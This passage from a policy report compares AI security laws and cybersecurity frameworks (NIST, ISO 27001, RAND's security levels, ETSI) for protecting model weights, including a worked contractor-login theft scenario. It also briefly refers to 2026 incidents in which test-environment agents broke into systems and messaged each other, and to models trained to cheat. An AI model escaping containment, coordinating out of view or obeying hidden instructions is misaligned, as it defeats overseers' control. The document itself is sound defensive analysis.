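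Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that the only way to reduce the harm is "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". He says the labs currently make unsafe decisions and the American people bear the consequences. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had pressed for faster testing months before the attack and ignored staff concerns about security. Staff who raise such concerns would have more influence if their company expected to pay for the damage.

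Liability works best when a known victim has a measurable loss, as at Hugging Face. It works badly for stolen weights, because a state that had copied a model would keep quiet about it, and someone harmed years later would find it very hard to trace the attack to a lapse at a particular lab. The damage might also be more than any company could pay. For theft, it makes more sense to require good security in advance and check it. Liability also appears to be unpredictable, since Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Clear security rules would help companies with this too, because a lab could cite its compliance as evidence of care.

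### How specific the rules are

| Instrument | Who is bound | Threat it names | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable models in the EU | None in Article 55, which asks for "adequate" protection | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the company expects | AI Office and outside security reviewers | No separate fine, but a breach may count against the company under the Act |
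| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | "Internal or external parties", of unstated skill | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | New state office and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Pentagon framework | Companies selling AI to the department | Insiders, tampering and theft, with details left to the department | The department | Loss of contracts |
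| Executive Order 14409 | No private company | None that a developer must withstand | Government testers, if the developer agrees | None |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Models that break into systems | Auditors the companies hire, and their boards | None |

Only the EU code requires a company to name the attackers it intends to stop. California and New York mainly require companies to publish a policy, and leave the level of detail to the company. The accord addresses hacking by models most directly, but it is also the easiest to break without consequence.

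California could make labs' security claims easier to inspect with a short amendment requiring each framework to identify the attackers a lab's security is meant to stop, and how much time, money and inside help they are assumed to have. If a lab says it can keep out a well-funded criminal group, a hired team can test that claim by trying to break in with the same resources. A successful break-in proves much less about whether a lab met its commitment if the lab said only that it uses strong access controls. Naming the assumed attackers would tell a real one very little, and the large labs that signed the EU code have already had to do most of the work.

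## How the new standards compare with existing cybersecurity frameworks

The laws on frontier models let AI companies decide most details of their own security, but their customers are often stricter. Banks, hospitals and government departments usually want evidence of good security before they hand over their data, and they judge it against a handful of frameworks that are older than today's AI models.

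### The general frameworks

NIST SP 800-53 is the most detailed existing framework. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. It contains about 1,000 controls in 20 families (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*). No organisation applies them all. NIST offers three baseline sets of controls, for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high harm. An organisation starts from one of these, adds or removes controls, and sets the details that NIST leaves open. For example, the control on dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain commands, but the organisation decides which commands. Assessors then inspect records, interview staff and test systems, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

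The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is shorter and voluntary. It lists outcomes a company should achieve, such as limiting access to authorised users, and sorts them under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Companies use it to plan their security and explain it to their boards. NIST does not certify anyone against it.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing security. A company has to assess its risks, choose controls to deal with them and keep reviewing the results. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and a company can leave out any of them if it can justify doing so. An accredited certification body inspects the company and issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a visit each year.

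SOC 2 is a report that American business customers often request from software suppliers. The supplier designs its own controls, and an accounting firm examines them against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months.

Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports. The audits behind them did not prevent the break-ins of 2026, but they may not have covered the test environments, since a company chooses which parts of its business the auditors examine.

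### Rules for government cloud services

FedRAMP applies SP 800-53 to cloud services that US agencies use. Its own low, moderate and high baselines fill in many of the blanks that SP 800-53 leaves. An outside assessor tests the service, partly by trying to break in, and the provider has to keep supplying evidence afterwards. The Defense Department adds further requirements in numbered impact levels, up to IL6, whose rules the SL5 draft builds on.

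RAND built several existing government standards into its security levels. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, which protects sensitive government information on contractors' systems. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, and SL5 calls for protection equal to that for compartmented top-secret material. FedRAMP High is only one of many items at SL4, so RAND's experts evidently did not think the strictest rules for ordinary government cloud services would be enough to stop a leading state.

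### Two newer texts on AI

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) is a European standard for AI systems in general. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted it in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard's content to guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies and to a UK government code of practice.

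The standard has 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal, and a companion document explains how to assess whether a company conforms. Much of it is useful to deployers. They must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, log what the system and its users do, and test their plans for incidents and recovery.

The standard is much weaker on model weights. Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place where weights "could be confidential", which gives a lab about as much discretion as the word "adequate" does in the EU's AI Act. The standard also requires deployers to keep logs but only recommends that they analyse them. This leniency is odd, because several of the organisations involved in the incidents of 2026 had records of what was happening and did not look at them in time.

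Meeting ETSI's standard does not appear to simplify legal compliance either. Its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no linked EU directive or regulation.

NIST's equivalent is still a draft. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), applies the Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The profile assumes that an organisation already has a security programme, and it is "not meant to replace existing frameworks".

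NIST published a concept paper for the profile in February 2025 and the preliminary draft that December. The project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, shows that NIST held three more working sessions in spring 2026 and was still reviewing comments in mid-November, 21 months after the concept paper. The profile's new name follows the September order to say "super intelligence", although some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

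### Six threats compared

| Threat | What existing frameworks already require | What the new proposals add | What neither covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals weights | Strong login checks, limited access, prompt patching and logging | Fewer copies of the weights, restricted software for using them, and caps on outgoing data | A public service so busy that a theft could hide in its normal traffic |
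| An insider steals weights | Staff screening, least privilege and removal of access when people leave | Approval by several people, decoys, and closer vetting for more sensitive jobs | A dependable way for a private company to spot an employee whom a state has recruited |
| A state steals weights | Little, except for defence and classified systems | Isolated networks, shielded buildings and tamper-resistant chips | Evidence that these would stop a top-priority operation |
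| Customers misuse a model | Account security, and limits on how fast customers can query a model | Identity checks, tests of filters and a shared scale for jailbreaks | Attackers who switch to open-weight models |
| A model acts outside its test environment | Separate networks, minimal permissions and incident plans | Limits on messages between agents, written bounds for each task and live monitoring | Binding rules on training that rewards a model for cheating |
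| An attacker hijacks a deployer's agent | Least privilege, approved software and logging | NIST's planned overlays for agents and its draft list of attacks on them | A dependable way to stop a model from obeying hidden instructions |

The existing frameworks work best against the threats in the first two rows and the last, which resemble ones other companies have faced for years. They work worst against states. They would have prevented a lot of harm from the fifth row's threat in 2026, but they were written with human intruders in mind.

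### A contractor's stolen login

A hypothetical case shows how the frameworks differ in practice. Malware on a contractor's laptop steals the contractor's login at a frontier lab. The contractor maintains storage, so the account can reach a server that holds model weights. The thief logs in, finds the server and starts to copy the weights.

| Stage | ISO 27001 | SP 800-53 | RAND's SL3 | SL5 draft |
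|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Secure authentication (8.5) and security terms for suppliers (5.20) | Multifactor authentication (IA-2) and rules for outside staff (PS-7) | Checks on the device as well as the user | No login from outside, and an escort for contractors inside |
| Reaching the weights | Limits on privileged access (8.2) | Least privilege (AC-6), and dual authorisation (AC-3(2)) if selected | Approval by more than one person | Approval by two people, one of them a cleared custodian of the weights |
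| Copying them | Prevention of data leaks (8.12) | Prevention of exfiltration (SC-7(10)) if selected | Software that lets people use the weights but makes copying hard | A hardware cap on outgoing data |
| Being noticed | Monitoring (8.16) | Alerts for unusual account use (AC-2(12)) | Constant monitoring by people and software, plus decoys | Closer monitoring of people in more sensitive jobs |

ISO 27001 has a relevant control for every stage of the theft, so a lab that applied it strictly might well stop the thief. But the standard does not specify how strict a lab must be. An auditor could reasonably accept a lab that requires a second login factor and reviews contractors' accounts every three months. These measures would not help much if the thief had taken over a session in which the contractor was already logged in, and had finished copying before the next review.

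SP 800-53 is more precise, but it makes dual authorisation and the control on exfiltration optional, and these are the two controls that would help most once a thief is inside. Even NIST's high baseline includes neither, so a lab could apply that baseline completely and a thief with one stolen account could still copy the weights.

At SL3, the lab no longer has that choice. RAND tells labs to assume that attackers have unauthorized access, and notes that measures against insiders also work against outsiders posing as them. In this case the thief would need approval from a second person, who should question why a storage contractor wants the weights. The protection is weaker if approvers are busy and say yes to everything, which a lab can test by sending them a few fake requests.

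At SL5, a criminal who bought stolen passwords could not use them from outside the building. Thiergart and colleagues require anyone who enters the secure area to pass through a pair of interlocking doors, and a contractor would need an escort too. They also extend the lab's vetting levels to outside developers' staff. A state could still recruit the contractor or the escort.

Most of the improvement in this scenario comes with SL3, which costs far less than SL5. SL3 also uses established measures, such as dual authorisation, monitoring and decoys, which SP 800-53 covers. RAND's contribution was to make them compulsory for a particular kind of file.

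### Whether the existing frameworks are enough

The EFF comes closest to making a case for leaving the existing frameworks alone, arguing that longstanding practices could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face break-in. NIST offers some support, saying that its risk management process, which organisations follow to choose and check controls, can apply to any information system "without modification". But this applies only to the process, and NIST is writing new guidance on the controls.

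The SL5 draft is the most demanding AI security standard published so far, but apart from its rules for secure buildings, it consists of additions to existing NIST controls.

The October guidance on agents from NIST, NSA and CISA also refers to existing frameworks. Its first practice, on technical controls, has ten parts. Eight refer to outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework, and one refers to NIST's guide to incident response. The remaining part, on giving agents clear instructions about the limits of their task, refers to neither.

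Some of these links are loose, however, because the cited outcome is too general to help someone who doesn't already know what to look for. For example, the guidance recommends limiting communication between agents and cites an outcome about protecting networks from unauthorised access and use. A security team could meet that outcome by any normal standard without checking whether the agents in a test can send each other messages, as OpenAI's agents did.

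Critics also make a good point that the existing frameworks don't specify which attackers a lab must defend against. "Applied in full" has no clear meaning for a catalogue from which each user selects controls. NIST's baselines depend on how much harm a failure would cause, and ISO 27001 depends on the company's own view of its risks. A lab could record theft by a foreign state as an accepted risk and keep its certificate. Two labs with the same certificate could therefore be protecting their weights against very different attackers.

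At least one of the older frameworks does name an attacker. NIST SP 800-172, which Ee and colleagues list among the existing frameworks, adds requirements aimed at "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for patient, well-funded intruders, many of whom work for states. But it protects certain government information that contractors hold, so it wouldn't normally cover a lab's weights, which are usually the lab's own property.

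Weights also need some controls that would make little sense for other data. A cap on outgoing data can help protect a weight file because the file is huge, but it could not protect a hospital's patient records, where even a small leak would be serious. Thiergart and colleagues note that a lab would need other controls if its models stopped being much larger than their outputs. A general framework is unlikely to lead a company to cap outgoing data without weight-specific advice.

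The existing frameworks are weakest on a model's own conduct. A control incident originates with the AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident, as NIST, NSA and CISA explain, targets a system or its information. One event can be both, but a company whose procedures begin when someone attacks its systems may have no procedure for an agent that quietly does something it was not asked to do.

The three agencies also define a near-miss as an event in which nothing went wrong but there was a foreseeable or imminent risk that something would. This could be one of the most useful additions. If a rule had required OpenAI's staff to record and report the agents' message board when they first saw it, the company might have kept its tests switched off in July.

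Existing cybersecurity frameworks already contain most of the controls that labs need to protect against theft, but they do not require labs to choose the right ones. They are much less useful for dealing with a model that misbehaves on its own.

### Proposals to adapt the frameworks

In October 2023, Ee and colleagues proposed adapting cybersecurity frameworks to frontier AI. They described three approaches, which they thought would work best together. A company can organise its work by function, as the Cybersecurity Framework does. It can list what to do at each stage of a model's life, from design to use. It can also start from the methods that attackers use.

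They applied the first two to the voluntary commitments that leading labs had made to the White House that July. The commitments left gaps in risk management, pre-release review, and monitoring and incident response after release. OpenAI fell short on monitoring and incident response in 2026.

Ee and colleagues also pointed out that AI had no equivalent of SP 800-53's detailed list of controls, and asked NIST or an industry body to write one. NIST's unfinished overlays come closest to such a list. The SL5 draft provided one sooner, but only for one narrow purpose. MITRE's own proposal, SAFE-AI, adds AI concerns to the steps in NIST's risk management process. It uses ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to identify which existing controls AI affects.

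On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft that names and classifies attacks on AI agents and describes ways to reduce the damage, with comments open until 18 December. Shared names should make it easier for deployers to ask suppliers to test for particular attacks. A week earlier, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings of a May meeting with more than 400 participants. The future work it lists includes updating the agency's incident response guide and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

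MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue needs a different kind of change. Guru and colleagues found that it has a gap for models that run an attack from stage to stage by themselves. Many security teams use ATT&CK to check which techniques they can detect, but a team could detect every technique on its list and still fail to stop such an attack if it takes an hour to investigate each alert and the model completes several stages in that time. New entries would at least prompt teams to measure how quickly they respond to a whole sequence. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was discussing changes with MITRE.

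Ee and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and recommended a shared, restricted-access catalogue of the ways people might use frontier models to harm others. They also warned that threat-based frameworks address only adversaries. Even a much improved ATT&CK would therefore be a poor guide to the break-ins during testing, because nobody had told the models to attack the companies they broke into.

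### Certificates, audits and test attacks

A standard is only as useful as the checks behind it, and the frameworks differ more in their checks than in their controls.

Self-assessment is the weakest check. Companies assess themselves against the Cybersecurity Framework, and labs write their own safety policies. Even the strict SL5 draft lets a lab's own security chief approve a site. Self-assessment is cheap and keeps sensitive details inside the company, but it relies on the judgment of the people with the most reason to be optimistic.

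To get an ISO 27001 certificate, a company must pass an inspection by an outside auditor. The certificate is good evidence that the company has a working process for managing security, but poor evidence that it could keep out a particular attacker, because the auditor does not normally try to break in. A customer who wants to know which controls the company left out has to ask for a separate document.

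A SOC 2 Type 2 report describes the controls the auditor tested and any failures the auditor found, although companies usually show it only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. Auditors generally check samples, which catches common errors more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a lab has 200 contractor accounts, two of which wrongly have access to the model weights. A thief could steal the weights through either account, but an auditor who checks 25 accounts at random has about a 77% chance of missing both.

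FedRAMP is the strongest of the established schemes because it combines an audit with a penetration test and continuous monitoring. But its assessors examine a service that handles government data, so a lab that passes has not shown that the research cluster where it trained the model is equally secure.

RAND relies more on test attacks and makes them harder at each level. SL2 requires outside reviews. At SL3, the lab must hire a well-funded, elite outside team, let it see the system's design and code, and have it test what an insider could do. At SL4, testers try to copy the weights. ETSI recommends independent testers but doesn't require them.

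A test attack would be a better check on the contractor scenario than an audit. With the lab's permission, testers could take over a real contractor's account and see how far they got and how long the lab took to notice. An auditor would probably confirm only that the lab had a policy on contractors' accounts.

Even the SL5 draft sets no interval for testing whether data can get out. Thiergart and colleagues kept NIST's requirement to run such tests, but a lab could satisfy it with one test every few years. They could fix this in a single line, for instance by requiring a test every quarter and after any major change to the network.

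Labs should test containment the same way. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that both people and AI systems try to defeat the controls on an agent before anyone relies on them, and that testers use AI only where an escape could not harm critical systems. An ordinary security audit of OpenAI's test environment might have found some of its weaknesses, but releasing a capable agent inside a sealed copy of that environment would have more closely reproduced what happened in July.

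Test attacks are expensive, and a failed one does not prove that the weights are safe. Labs also have good reason not to publish the details, because publishing them could help a real thief. But customers and regulators would learn more from a report of how much the testers spent, how long they had, what access they started with and whether they reached the weights than from a certificate. A lab could publish such a report without revealing the testers' methods.
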